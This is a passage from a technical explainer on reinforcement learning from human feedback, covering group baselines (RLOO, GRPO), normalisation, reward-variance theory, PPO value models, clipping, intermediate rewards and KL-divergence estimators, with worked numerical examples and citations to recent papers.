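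All of this assumes that the responses come from the policy being updated. In a small simulation, Tang and colleagues drew responses from the reference model instead and applied the usual update with its KL penalty, and the policy did not reach the optimum.

### Baselines from a group of responses

A baseline needs an estimate of the expected reward. REINFORCE can use a running average of past rewards, but that ignores differences between prompts. PPO trains a value model to predict the reward. A third option is to sample several responses to the same prompt and compare them, which needs no extra network.

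For each response, REINFORCE leave-one-out (RLOO) uses the average score of the other responses as the baseline. Excluding the response's own score keeps the baseline independent of that response, as the proof requires. Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which DeepSeek researchers introduced in 2024 for mathematical reasoning, subtracts the average of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation. If four responses to one prompt score 0, 1, 1 and 3, the mean is 1.25 and the standard deviation is 1.09.

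| Score | Score minus group mean | RLOO advantage | GRPO advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.25 | −1.67 | −1.15 |
| 1 | −0.25 | −0.33 | −0.23 |
| 1 | −0.25 | −0.33 | −0.23 |
| 3 | 1.75 | 2.33 | 1.61 |

Every RLOO advantage is 4/3 times the number in the column before it. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) shows that the factor for a group of K responses is always K / (K − 1), so including a response's own score in the mean has the same effect as slightly lowering the learning rate.

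Small groups give noisy baselines, so advantages are right only on average over many groups. A response with a score of 1 is better than this policy's average of 0.70, but here it gets a negative advantage because the group happens to contain a C. In a group without a C, the same response would get a positive advantage.

When every response in a group gets the same score, the advantages are all zero and the group produces no update. This is common when an automatic check marks answers right or wrong. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* (2026), a training recipe for operations research problems, tested three ways to get a training signal from such groups. One replaced the group mean with a small positive constant whenever every response failed, which gave them all negative advantages. The final recipe kept the plain group mean.

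### Dividing by the standard deviation

GRPO's division removes the scale of the scores. If the four responses had scored 1.00, 1.01, 1.01 and 1.03, their GRPO advantages would still be −1.15, −0.23, −0.23 and 1.61, apart from the effect of a small constant that implementations add to avoid dividing by zero. Their RLOO advantages would shrink to between −0.017 and 0.023. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications for Open-Ended Post-Training* (2026) compares two groups of responses, one with scores of 0, 0.5 and 1 and the other with scores of 0.45, 0.5 and 0.55. The division gives both groups the same advantages, even though the gap in quality is large in the first and slight in the second.

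The division can amplify errors in a learned reward model's scores. When four responses are about equally good, most of the difference between their scores may be noise, and the division scales that noise up to the size of a real difference in quality. *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that, other things being equal, a lower bound on the error of the estimated gradient is inversely proportional to the variance of the rewards.

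The division also changes what the policy is trained to maximise. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) explains that the division multiplies each prompt's update by a factor that depends on the policy and the sampled responses, so the average update is generally no longer the gradient of the original objective. For rewards of 0 or 1, *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) shows that in large groups the division multiplies the gradient of p, the policy's probability of answering a question correctly, by 1 / √(p(1 − p)). This factor is 2 at p = 0.5 and about 10 at p = 0.01 or p = 0.99, so very hard and very easy questions get extra weight. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) called this a difficulty bias and removed the division in its version, known as Dr. GRPO.

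The most relevant experiment for RLHF is in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations* (2025), which used a Bradley–Terry reward model. Removing the division improved both the quality of the responses, measured by win rates on two standard tests, and their diversity. Removing it made little difference when the rewards were accurate right-or-wrong scores. The paper's explanation is that the division does harm when scores are noisy and close together. *Prompt-Level Reward Specifications* also found faster improvement without the division in a diagnostic run where a language model graded open-ended answers. *Part I* (2025), a comparison of training techniques for reasoning, found that removing the division helped on easy data, where nearly all responses earned the same reward, and changed little elsewhere.

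Other evidence favours keeping the division. *Why GRPO Needs Normalization* (2026) argues that it acts as an adaptive step size, taking larger steps on questions where the rewards vary little, though the analysis covers only right-or-wrong rewards and a simplified policy. In *GDPO* (2026), a model learned to call software tools with one reward for correctness and another for format. Without the division, 0% of its outputs were well formed, compared with 76% under ordinary GRPO and 81% when each reward was normalised separately. However, this problem came from combining two rewards. For a single learned reward model, the case for leaving the division out is stronger.

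### From PPO to simpler algorithms

Early RLHF systems used PPO, which uses an additional value model. *Back to Basics* (Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues, 2024) questioned whether language models needed PPO. Researchers had designed it for agents that start from random behaviour, where noisy gradients can ruin a policy. A fine-tuned language model already concentrates its probability on a few sensible tokens at each position, so Ahmadian and colleagues expected noise to cause fewer problems. They also argued that a whole response could count as one action, since the reward model scores only complete responses.

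The experiments used models of about 7 billion parameters, trained on two sets of human preferences, one for summaries of Reddit posts and one for helpful and harmless dialogue. GPT-4 then compared each model's outputs with reference summaries or the dialogue responses that people had preferred. The table gives the percentage of comparisons that each method won.

| Method | Summaries (Pythia) | Dialogue (Pythia) | Dialogue (Llama) |
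|---|---|---|---|
| RLOO, 4 responses per prompt | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |
| RLOO, 2 responses per prompt | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| REINFORCE with running average | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| DPO | 66.6 | 39.0 | 61.9 |

RLOO beat PPO in every column, by as much as 32 points. The largest gap probably overstates PPO's weakness. On the dialogue data, PPO's Llama model wrote responses of 16.5 tokens on average, against 60.6 for RLOO with four responses, which suggests that the PPO run went wrong in a way that better tuning might have fixed. Ahmadian and colleagues also did not run human evaluations or study over-optimisation. Their results still showed that a much simpler algorithm could work for RLHF.

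Most recent open recipes use groups of responses instead of a value model. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) uses GRPO with 128 prompts per step and 16 responses to each, and makes one update per batch of 2,048 responses. *Olmo 3* (2025), which trains on automatically checked answers and other rewards, does not divide by the standard deviation and discards groups whose rewards are identical. *SLAI T-Rex-V2* also subtracts only the group mean. *Can We Tell What GRPO Post-Training Added?* (2026) still uses the division, training with eight responses per prompt through TRL, a widely used software library.

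NVIDIA's recent recipes also use a different kind of reward model, a generative one, which writes out the strengths and weaknesses of two responses before scoring them. In the RLHF stage of *Nemotron-Cascade 2* (2026), this model compares every pair of responses sampled for a prompt, and the results are combined into one reward per response. *Nemotron 3.5 Bolt 74B-A9B 24GB* (2026) also uses a generative reward model in its RLHF stage, then applies GRPO to tasks that involve software tools.

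### Reward variance and the speed of learning

Developers usually judge a reward model by its accuracy, the share of pairs that it puts in the right order, but the policy gradient also depends on how far apart the scores are. In the three-response example, the sizes of the logit gradients add up to 0.35 + 0.12 + 0.23 = 0.70, which is the average distance between a response's score and the mean score. This distance can never exceed the standard deviation of the scores, which is 0.90 here. If a reward model gives nearly equal scores to everything the policy is likely to write, the gradients are close to zero, even if its ranking is perfect. Scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.03 would put the three responses in the same order, but the gradients would be 100 times smaller.

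Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, built a theory on this fact. They define reward variance as the variance of a reward model's scores over a given policy's responses to a prompt. Their first theorem gives a minimum training time for raising the expected reward by a fixed amount. This minimum scales as the average reward variance to the power −1/3, so a variance 1,000 times smaller makes it ten times longer. They prove this by showing that low reward variance makes the higher derivatives of the objective small as well as the initial gradient, so the gradient cannot grow quickly once training begins.

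A reward model can have high accuracy and low reward variance, or the reverse, because accuracy depends only on the order of the scores. A second theorem shows that for any starting policy, there is a perfectly accurate reward model with which improvement takes arbitrarily long, and one that puts almost every pair in the wrong order but leads to quick improvement. The inaccurate model works because it scores one good response far above all the others. A third theorem shows that the best reward model depends on the policy, because a model may give clearly different scores to one policy's typical responses but similar scores to another's.

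To test this, Razin and colleagues fine-tuned Pythia-2.8B, a small open model, with RLOO. They used ArmoRM, a strong existing reward model, in place of human preferences. They trained five reward models on its judgements, varying the share of comparisons that used the policy's own responses from 0% to 100%. They made a sixth by compressing ArmoRM's scores without changing their order, which gave the new model perfect accuracy but low variance. Before fine-tuning, they put all the rewards on a common scale, so that differences in variance reflected how well each model separated the policy's responses.

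The perfectly accurate model with low variance raised the true reward, as measured by ArmoRM, much more slowly than less accurate models did. After one pass through the prompts, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.83 with reward variance, −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own responses, and 0.94 with the average of reward variance and accuracy. Early in training, one of the learned reward models raised the true reward faster than training on ArmoRM's own scores did, but that advantage did not last. With longer training on a learned reward model, the true reward levelled off sooner and sometimes fell.

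A second experiment used four public reward models and several policies, and the best reward model depended on the policy. The least accurate of the four on a standard benchmark had the highest reward variance for every policy. It produced the largest gains in its own score, but these did not carry over to the true reward. A reward model therefore needs both accuracy and variance. *Discriminative Policy Optimization for Token-Level Reward Models* (2025) separately found that high test accuracy does not necessarily lead to a better policy.

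All three theorems assume exact gradients, and the second and third also assume a policy with a separate logit for every response, as in the example here. The correlations come from a handful of reward models, including one the researchers built as an extreme case, and Razin and colleagues note that the relationship between accuracy and improvement can change depending on which models are included. The true reward was itself a score from another reward model, not human judgement.

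Multiplying the scores by a constant raises their variance, but in preliminary experiments it did not change the pattern. When the true gradient is close to zero, noise dominates estimates from a few samples, and scaling enlarges the noise along with the signal. GRPO does this kind of rescaling for each prompt when it divides by the standard deviation. Razin and colleagues suggest sampling more responses per prompt, or training the reward model to produce wider gaps between its scores. Of the five reward models in their experiment, the one trained entirely on the policy's own responses had the highest variance, 0.630 compared with 0.314 for the one trained on none. It was also the most accurate on those responses, but the least accurate on responses from elsewhere.

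### Training only on the best responses

The size of the scores doesn't matter if training uses only their order. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, the policy generates several responses to each prompt, the reward model scores them, and supervised fine-tuning makes the highest-scoring one more likely. For the group with scores of 0, 1, 1 and 3, the weights on the four responses are 0, 0, 0 and 1, compared with −1.67, −0.33, −0.33 and 2.33 in RLOO. Scores of 1.00, 1.01, 1.01 and 1.03 would lead to the same choice, so low variance in the reward model's scores does no harm as long as their ranking is right.

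In the three-response example, the best of four samples from the reference model is C 34% of the time, B 59% and A 6%. A policy trained until it matches the selected responses would produce them in those proportions, with an average reward of 1.63. Repeating the cycle of sampling, selection and training increases the share of C further.

The method is simple and stable, but it discards most of what the reward model computes. A response that wins narrowly gets the same weight as one that wins by a wide margin, and bad responses become less likely only because the selected ones become more likely. Ahmadian and colleagues compared RLOO with RAFT, a version of this method. Averaged over their three settings, RLOO won 61.9% of comparisons and RAFT won 59.5% with four responses per prompt. With two responses, the figures were 61.3% and 56.1%. RAFT also lost more reward when they added strong random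 noise to the scores, because a single wrong ranking can change which response it trains on.

When rewards are simply right or wrong, rejection sampling and policy-gradient methods differ less than they seem to. *What is the objective of reasoning with reinforcement learning?* (2025) shows that rejection sampling and GRPO each maximise an increasing function of p, the probability of a correct answer. On a single question, both therefore have the same goal as the plain policy gradient, which maximises p itself. The methods differ in how much weight they give each question. Rejection sampling, which trains only on correct answers, maximises log p in the simplest case, so it multiplies the gradient of p by 1/p. If the policy gets a question right 1% of the time, this multiplier is 100, compared with about 10 for GRPO and 1 for the plain policy gradient. At 99%, the multipliers are about 1, 10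 and 1.

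## Spreading one score over many tokens with PPO

The updates described so far give every token in a response the same advantage. If a 400-token answer scores badly because of one false sentence, training makes all 400 tokens less likely, including the good ones. These errors cancel out on average, because good tokens also appear in responses that score well, but this takes many samples. Working out which decisions earned a reward is called the credit assignment problem. PPO addresses it by training a value model and using it to give each token its own advantage.

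### A reward for each token

PPO treats writing as a series of decisions. At each one, the policy sees the prompt and the tokens so far and chooses the next token. The reward model's score arrives only at the end, but the KL penalty divides naturally among the tokens, because the log-ratio of a whole response is the sum of its tokens' log-ratios. Ivison, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Unpacking DPO and PPO*, write the usual token reward as

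rₜ = −β × log(π(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) / π_ref(yₜ | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁)), plus the score r(x, y) if yₜ is the last token.

For example, suppose a response of four tokens has a score of 2.0, β is 0.1, and the log-ratios are 0.5, −0.2, 1.0 and 0.3. The token rewards are then −0.05, 0.02, −0.10 and 1.97. The second is positive because the policy gives that token a lower probability than the reference model does. The rewards sum to 1.84, the penalised reward of the whole response (2.0 − 0.1 × 1.6).

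Dividing the reward this way therefore does not change what the policy learns to maximise (Brown, Wells and colleagues, 2025, *KL-Regularised Q-Learning*). This holds only without discounting, the common reinforcement learning practice of giving later rewards less weight. With a discount of 1% per token, a score 400 tokens later would count for about 2% of its value. Lambert notes that RLHF does not normally use discounting, since the aim is a good response as a whole.

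### Advantages from a value model

A token cannot affect rewards that came before it, so its credit should depend on the return, the sum of the rewards from that token onwards. In the example, the returns are 1.84, 1.89, 1.87 and 1.97. The value model predicts each token's return from the text before it. Suppose its predictions are 1.0, 1.2, 1.5 and 1.6. Subtracting them from the returns gives advantages of 0.84, 0.69, 0.37 and 0.37. Each prediction is a valid baseline because it does not depend on the token itself.

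These advantages include the effects of everything the policy happened to write later. The first token gets the largest share of credit, although the response may have turned out well because of a later choice. One can instead look a single step ahead and ask how much the token changed the expected outcome:

δₜ = rₜ + Vₜ₊₁ − Vₜ

Here Vₜ is the prediction before token t, and the prediction after the last token is zero. The second token raised the prediction from 1.2 to 1.5 and received a reward of 0.02, so δ is 0.32. The third raised it by 0.1 but received a KL penalty of 0.10, so δ is zero.

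Generalised advantage estimation (GAE), which PPO normally uses, blends the two approaches with a parameter λ (lambda) between 0 and 1:

Aₜ = δₜ + λδₜ₊₁ + λ²δₜ₊₂ + …

| | Token 1 | Token 2 | Token 3 | Token 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Token reward | −0.05 | 0.02 | −0.10 | 1.97 |
| Value prediction before the token | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Advantage, λ = 1 | 0.84 | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0.37 |
| Advantage, λ = 0.95 | 0.77 | 0.65 | 0.35 | 0.37 |
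| Advantage, λ = 0 | 0.15 | 0.32 | 0.00 | 0.37 |

At λ = 1, the later predictions in the sum cancel, leaving the return minus Vₜ. At λ = 0, only the first term remains.

A lower λ reduces noise because each advantage depends less on which later tokens happen to be sampled, but it also makes the advantages more sensitive to the value model's errors. Suppose the value model predicts 1.9 before the third token when the correct value is 1.5. At λ = 0, the second token's advantage rises from 0.32 to 0.72 and the third's drops from 0.00 to −0.40, so training reinforces the second token too strongly and discourages the third solely because of this error. At λ = 1, the second token's advantage stays at 0.69. The third's falls to −0.03, but here the error only makes the baseline worse, which adds noise without changing the average gradient.

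With λ = 0.95, the setting Ivison and colleagues used, the last δ has a weight of only 0.6% in the advantage of a token 100 places earlier. So in a long response, the score reaches the early tokens almost entirely through the value model's predictions. To avoid this, some recent systems raise λ with the length of the response. *To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) sets λ = 1 − 1/(αH) for a response of H tokens. With α = 1.5, the actual return has a weight of about 0.51 in the first token's advantage, however long the response is.

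Ahmadian and colleagues trained their Llama model with RLHF at λ values of 0, 0.5, 0.95 and 1. The reward fell steadily as λ decreased. In that setting, the noise evidently mattered less than the value model's errors.

### Training the value model

The value model learns from the same rollouts as the policy. Its loss is the squared difference between each prediction and the return that followed:

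loss = ½ × (Vₜ − Gₜ)², averaged over tokens

The targets Gₜ in the example are the four returns, 1.84, 1.89, 1.87 and 1.97, so training pushes all four predictions up. At λ = 1, the policy update uses these same prediction errors as its advantages. As the value model improves, each advantage shrinks towards the part of the return that nobody could have predicted before the policy chose the token.

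Developers often initialize the value model with the reward model's weights. Both networks take text as input and output one number, so the architecture can stay the same, and the reward model has already learned which text should score highly. Ouyang and colleagues did this for InstructGPT, and Ivison and colleagues followed them. Other implementations start from the SFT model and add a new output layer. The policy and the value model can also share one network with two output layers, which saves memory.

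A reward model is an incomplete starting point for a value model, because its training covers only the final token. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* measured how often ordinary reward models picked the better of two responses after reading only the first half of each. The seven models were right 48% to 60% of the time, where chance is 50%, compared with 84% to 94% on complete responses. Accuracy at the halfway point rose to between 58% and 89% when two terms were added to the reward model's loss, one pulling each intermediate output towards the final score and one pulling it towards the next output. A single network trained this way could serve as both reward model and value model in PPO, which cut peak memory by 27% and the time per step by 19% without making the policy worse.

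The value model also has to adjust as the policy trains, because the policy's expected return changes. Ivison and colleagues tried to speed up training by generating 512 responses at a time and updating on them in batches of 64. The run became unstable, which they found was because the value model was learning too slowly to give reliable advantages. Recomputing the value model's predictions before each update fixed the problem. The faster schedule took 12 hours instead of 60 and lowered the average test score from 61.7 to 61.1.

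Even a stable value model may not help assign credit to individual tokens. *Rethinking Critic Learning in PPO* (2026) reports "value flattening", in which PPO's value models distinguish good responses from bad ones but miss the changes in value within a response. In the example, if the value model predicted 1.3 at all four positions, the advantages at λ = 1 would be 0.54, 0.59, 0.57 and 0.67, giving every token nearly the same credit. At λ = 0, they would be −0.05, 0.02, −0.10 and 0.67, giving almost all the credit to the last token. *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026) tried two established remedies, training the value model before the policy and using full returns as its targets, and found them insufficient.

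### Clipping

Generating responses takes most of the time in PPO, more than 95% of it in Ivison and colleagues' runs, so it is tempting to make several updates from each batch. After the first update, however, the policy is no longer the one that wrote the batch. PPO corrects for this with a ratio for each token, ρ, which is the token's probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the old policy, the one that wrote the batch. It then maximises the average over tokens of

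min(ρ × A, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) × A)

The clip function replaces any ratio outside the range with the nearest endpoint. A common value of ε is 0.2, which gives a range of 0.8 to 1.2. Before the first update, every ratio is 1 and the gradient is the ordinary policy gradient.

Suppose the old policy gave the first token in the example a probability of 0.20 and earlier updates on the same batch have raised it to 0.26, so the ratio is 1.3. With an advantage of 0.84, the unclipped product is 1.3 × 0.84 = 1.09 and the clipped product is 1.2 × 0.84 = 1.01. The minimum is the clipped product, which does not change with small changes in the weights, so this token contributes no gradient. If the advantage were −0.84, the products would be −1.09 and −1.01. The minimum would then be the unclipped product, and its gradient would push the probability back down. Clipping thus removes the gradient only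 when it would push the ratio further outside the clipping range. It does not cap the ratio, which can still pass 1.2 if one update overshoots or if updates for other tokens change the same weights.

Clipping and the KL penalty compare the policy with different earlier versions of itself. Clipping uses the old policy, which wrote the batch, and the KL penalty uses the reference model. If the reference model gives this token a probability of 0.10, the token's log-ratio when the batch is written is log(0.20 / 0.10) = 0.69, and at β = 0.1 its reward falls by 0.07. That deduction stays fixed during the updates on the batch, so it doesn't limit how far they go. When the next batch begins, the policy that gives the token 0.26 becomes the old policy and the ratio returns to 1, but the log-ratio to the reference model has grown to 0.96. Clipping alone would let the token's probability rise by about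 20% per batch, or about sixfold over ten batches. Only the KL penalty opposes that drift. Papers sometimes fail to distinguish the two models. A formula in Ivison and colleagues' appendix puts the reference model in the denominator of PPO's ratio, while Ahmadian and colleagues state that the old policy and the reference model are not the same.

Clipping often has little effect in RLHF. Ahmadian and colleagues found that it affected less than 5% of the loss on average, and that removing it did no harm and may have helped slightly. Ivison and colleagues' default was one update per batch, which makes every ratio 1, so clipping never takes effect.

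### An open PPO recipe from 2024

*Unpacking DPO and PPO* documented these choices when few developers published theirs. Ivison and colleagues started from Tülu 2 13B, an openly released fine-tune of Llama 2, and trained it with PPO and with DPO on the same five preference datasets. Over 11 benchmarks, PPO averaged 0.7 points higher than DPO. It scored 2.9 points higher in coding, 2.3 higher in safety and 1.3 higher in reasoning, but 2.5 lower in truthfulness. Ahmadian and colleagues had found PPO well behind DPO on dialogue in the same year, so the ranking depended heavily on the implementation and the tests. Ivison and colleagues did not compare PPO with RLOO or other methods without a value model.

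They also varied the reward model, training one pair only on UltraFeedback, a dataset of preferences generated by GPT-4, and another pair on a larger mixture of datasets. The table shows each reward model's performance on RewardBench, how much the SFT model's answers improved when the reward model's highest-scored answer out of 16 was used, and how well a 13-billion-parameter policy did after PPO training with that reward model.

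| Reward model | RewardBench | Gain from best of 16 | Mathematics (GSM8K) after PPO | All benchmarks after PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13B, UltraFeedback | 61.0 | 5.8 | 53.0 | 62.2 |
| 13B, mixture | 79.8 | 7.3 | 51.0 | 61.6 |
| 70B, UltraFeedback | 73.6 | 10.3 | 58.0 | 62.8 |
| 70B, mixture | 73.9 | 9.5 | 51.5 | 61.8 |

A reward model more than five times as large raised the math score by 5 points but the overall average by only 0.6. The reward model with the best RewardBench score produced the worst of the four policies. Large reward models helped most when the training prompts resembled the test questions. The best policy trained on prompts from GSM8K's training set scored 62% on GSM8K, up from 46% before PPO.

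The larger reward model also worked with a weaker KL penalty. Ivison and colleagues tried β at 0.01, 0.025, 0.0325 and 0.05. They chose 0.05 for the 13B reward models, whose policies got much worse overall at lower values, and 0.0325 for the 70B ones. Scores on AlpacaEval 2, however, were highest at the lowest β, even as accuracy in mathematics fell. GPT-4 judges that benchmark, and the reward models had learned GPT-4's preferences, so a policy that followed its reward model more closely scored higher.

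### Does a value model earn its cost?

A value model is another large network to store and train. For RLHF with a learned reward model, the most direct evidence that it may not be worth adding comes from Ahmadian and colleagues. Besides full PPO, they tested a plain policy gradient with a value model as the baseline, λ = 1 and no clipping. It won 70.4% of comparisons on summaries, and 36.4% and 52.3% on dialogue with the two base models. REINFORCE, which used a running average as its baseline instead of a separate prediction at every token, did slightly better in all three cases.

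The largest recent test is Wei and colleagues' comparison of PPO with GRPO, which varied the batch size across more than 1,200 training runs, 96 of them with language models. In mathematics, with a 3-billion-parameter model, the best version of PPO led by 1.9 to 2.7 points when each update used 4 or 16 responses. With 1,024 or more responses, GRPO tied or led. A 4-billion-parameter model trained on command-line tasks of up to 64 turns showed the same pattern at larger batch sizes. PPO led by up to 5.9 points at 128 and 512 attempts per update, and the methods tied at 2,048.

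The explanation follows from the trade-off in λ. Larger batches average out noise, but they do not reduce a bias that the value model introduces. Wei and colleagues approximate how well a batch's gradient lines up with the true one, on a scale where 1 is perfect, as

c / √(1 + ν/B)

where B is the batch size, ν measures the noise and c is the alignment that remains when the noise has gone. Take an invented case in which a method without a value model has c = 1 and ν = 900, and PPO has c = 0.8 and ν = 100. With 100 responses, PPO's alignment is 0.57 and the other method's is 0.32. With 10,000, the figures are 0.80 and 0.96, and the lines cross at about 1,300. In mathematics, the version of PPO that relied most on its value model's predictions did fall behind GRPO from 1,024 responses onwards, while the versions that relied on them less stayed level.

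Compute use follows the same pattern. On the command-line tasks, PPO with 128 attempts per update matched the score of GRPO with 512, using about a quarter of the compute (91 GPU-hours versus 342). At 2,048 attempts per update, GRPO reached the same score as PPO with 18% to 29% less compute.

Both language-model tasks had automatically checked rewards, and Wei and colleagues let their value models see reference answers or the grading tests. Open-ended chat has nothing comparable, so a value model would probably do worse there. The command-line results also come from only one training run per setting. A value model that needs less compute does not clearly offer a better trade-off between performance and training time. In *Are Dense Rewards Worth Their Tokens in GRPO?*, Singh, Chen and colleagues (2026) replaced the value network with a simple regression on the policy's hidden states, again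 on automatically checked mathematics. Used only as a baseline, the regression scored 0.7 points above ordinary GRPO after both had generated the same number of tokens. But fitting it added almost a quarter to the training time, and at equal training time it scored 0.7 points below ordinary GRPO.

A value model therefore seems most worthwhile when each attempt is long and takes a lot of compute, and batches are small. Ordinary RLHF on short chat responses is nearly the opposite.

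### Rewards before the end of the response

A value model estimates how to divide a single score among the tokens. Another option is to supply more rewards by scoring tokens, short segments or reasoning steps as they occur. A network trained to score reasoning steps is called a process reward model, and some are trained on human labels for each step. At λ = 1, a bad value prediction adds noise, but a bad intermediate reward becomes part of the objective, and the policy exploits it more thoroughly as training continues. As one safeguard, *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* proposes crediting each token with the change it makes to the predicted final score. These changes add up to the final score, so the total reward of a response stays the same.

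*Segmenting Text and Learning Their Rewards for Improved RLHF in Language Model* (Yin, Yang and colleagues, 2025) compared rewards at several levels of detail in ordinary RLHF. Each level had its own reward model, trained on the same human and AI preferences between whole responses and then used to train Phi-3-mini, a 3.8-billion-parameter model, with PPO. For the segment-level reward model, a new segment began wherever the SFT model was very uncertain about the next token, on the theory that the rest of a phrase is easy to predict once it has started. The reward model scored each segment, and its loss compared the two responses' average segment scores. The table gives win rates on AlpacaEval 2, with and without a correction for the judge's preference for long answers, and on Arena-Hard, a set of difficult user requests.

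| What the reward model scored | AlpacaEval 2, corrected for length (%) | AlpacaEval 2, uncorrected (%) | Average length (characters) | Arena-Hard (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No PPO training | 18.89 | 14.41 | 1,473 | 25.1 |
| Whole response | 27.05 | 29.07 | 2,164 | 31.3 |
| Each sentence | 25.56 | 32.92 | 2,626 | 32.8 |
| Each segment | 31.05 | 34.53 | 2,257 | 34.0 |
| Each token | 27.82 | 26.46 | 1,940 | 27.2 |
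| Each segment, with an ordinary reward model | 14.39 | 6.46 | 691 | 11.1 |

Segment rewards did best, but making rewards finer-grained did not help by itself. Sentence rewards raised the uncorrected win rate largely by making answers longer, and once the win rate was corrected for length, they did worse than a single final score. Token rewards did worse than a single score on Arena-Hard with this base model, but better with the two other base models that Yin and colleagues tried. In their examples, the token-level model gave high rewards to fragments of words for no obvious reason.

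The last row shows the most serious failure, in which an ordinary reward model scored segments, something it had not been trained to do. The policy ended up worse than before training, and its answers were less than half as long. This fits the finding that such models' outputs are close to chance halfway through a response. The segment rewards also needed normalising, because PPO added them up and any constant offset would reward or punish length. Yin and colleagues adjusted the rewards' mean and spread according to each segment's position in the response. Without any normalisation, the length-corrected win rate dropped from 31.05% to 19.64%.

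Intermediate rewards can also come from sampling. Singh and colleagues cut each solution to a math problem at five places and had the policy write four continuations from each cut. The share of continuations that reached the right answer was the estimated value at that point, and each segment's reward was the change in value from its start to its end. If one in four continuations from the start of a segment succeeded and three in four from its end did, the segment's reward was 0.5. This method needs no value model and no human labels for steps, but the continuations made up 91% of all generated tokens.

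For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, this reward beat ordinary GRPO by 1.5 points after the same number of updates. With the same number of generated tokens, GRPO could make 584 updates instead of 50 and finished 14.3 points ahead. At equal training time, GRPO led by 7.8 points. Using one continuation per cut narrowed that gap to 2.2 points. Singh and colleagues acknowledge that VinePPO, an earlier method built on the same idea, outperformed GRPO, though it took samples at every reasoning step and started from models fine-tuned on the task.

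Putting more weight on the intermediate rewards worsened the results. In a separate comparison at equal numbers of updates, accuracy with a high weight was 12.4 points lower than with ordinary GRPO, and the policy's KL divergence from its starting point was about 30 times as large as with a low weight. Yet on fresh samples, the reward's gradient still pointed in almost the same direction as an independent estimate of the accuracy gradient. Singh and colleagues think the policy was over-optimising a reward that was accurate at each step.

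## How the KL penalty is estimated and where it is applied

In the PPO example, each token's reward included a deduction of β times its log-ratio to the reference model. That log-ratio is an estimate of the KL divergence based on the single token the policy sampled. Other estimates exist, and many recent systems put the estimate in the loss instead of the reward. Some combinations of these choices train the policy towards a different goal, and one removes the penalty altogether.

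### Why the exact divergence is out of reach

The divergence over whole responses equals the sum of the next-token divergences at each position, averaged over responses that the policy writes. A computer can calculate the next-token divergence at a single position exactly by going through the 50,000 or so tokens in the vocabulary. But every possible beginning of a response has its own next-token divergence, and there are too many beginnings to cover, so training has to rely on the ones that the policy actually writes.

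*Better Estimation of the Kullback–Leibler Divergence Between Language Models* proposes a Rao–Blackwellised estimator, which reduces noise by replacing the sampled token's log-ratio with the exact average log-ratio over all possible next tokens. The estimator requires the full next-token distributions of both models at every position. Most implementations keep only the log-probability of the sampled token and apply one of three formulas.

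### K1, K2 and K3

Let u be the reference model's probability for the sampled token divided by the policy's. Suppose there are only two possible tokens. The policy gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, and the reference model gives them 0.3 and 0.7. The true KL divergence is 0.6 × log(0.6 / 0.3) + 0.4 × log(0.4 / 0.7) = 0.192 nats.

| Estimator | Formula | If the first token is sampled | If the second token is sampled | Average under the policy |
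|---|---|---|---|---|
| K1 | −log u | 0.693 | −0.560 | 0.192 |
| K2 | ½ (log u)² | 0.240 | 0.157 | 0.207 |
| K3 | u − 1 − log u | 0.193 | 0.190 | 0.192 |

K1 is the plain log-ratio. It is right on average, but neither of its two values is close to the true KL divergence of 0.192, and one is negative, which a KL divergence can never be. K2 is never negative and varies less, but its average is too high. K3 adds u − 1 to K1. The average of u under the policy is 0.6 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 1.75 = 1, so the added term averages zero and leaves K3 unbiased. The added term also cancels most of K1's noise.

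The names K1, K2 and K3 come from *Approximating KL Divergence* (Schulman, 2020), a blog post that compared the three estimators on pairs of normal distributions. When the true divergence was 0.005, the standard deviation of K1 was 20 times the true value, against 1.42 times for K2 and K3. At a true divergence of 0.5, the standard deviations were closer (2, 1.73 and 1.7 times the true value), but K2 was 25% too high on average. K3 was therefore the best of the three for measuring divergence, since it had about the same noise as K2 without the bias. The post does not discuss gradients, and a good estimator of the divergence can have a gradient that points in a different direction from the gradient of the divergence.

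### In the reward or in the loss

When the penalty is in the reward, the software multiplies the KL estimate by β and subtracts it from the score. The result multiplies the policy gradient like any other reward, and the software treats the penalty as a constant. If the penalty is in the loss instead, the software differentiates the estimate directly by backpropagating through the policy's log-probabilities. Ziegler and colleagues put K1 in the reward, as did later RLHF systems such as InstructGPT. GRPO popularized K3 in the loss.

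The two placements differ because the weights affect the divergence in two ways. They change the value of the estimate for a given token, and they change how often the policy samples that token. With K standing for any unbiased estimator, the full gradient has one term for each:

∇KL = E[∇K] + E[K × ∇log π]

A penalty in the loss supplies only the first term, and a penalty in the reward supplies only the second. Tang and Munos (2025), in *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL*, worked out what each estimator omits as a result.

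In the two-token example, with one logit per token, the derivative of the log-probability with respect to the first logit is 0.4 for the first token and −0.6 for the second. With K1 in the reward, sampling the first token gives a gradient estimate of 0.693 × 0.4 = 0.277, and sampling the second gives −0.560 × −0.6 = 0.336. Their average under the policy is 0.301, the exact gradient of the divergence. Training moves against this gradient, so it lowers the first logit and brings the policy closer to the reference model.

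With K1 in the loss, the reference model's probability is a constant, so it drops out of the gradient and leaves only ∇log π. This is 0.4 for the first token, which has probability 0.6, and −0.6 for the second, which has probability 0.4. The average is 0.6 × 0.4 − 0.4 × 0.6 = 0, so the penalty has no effect on average and only adds noise, however large β is. Subtracting a baseline from the reward is also safe because ∇log π averages to zero over samples from the policy.

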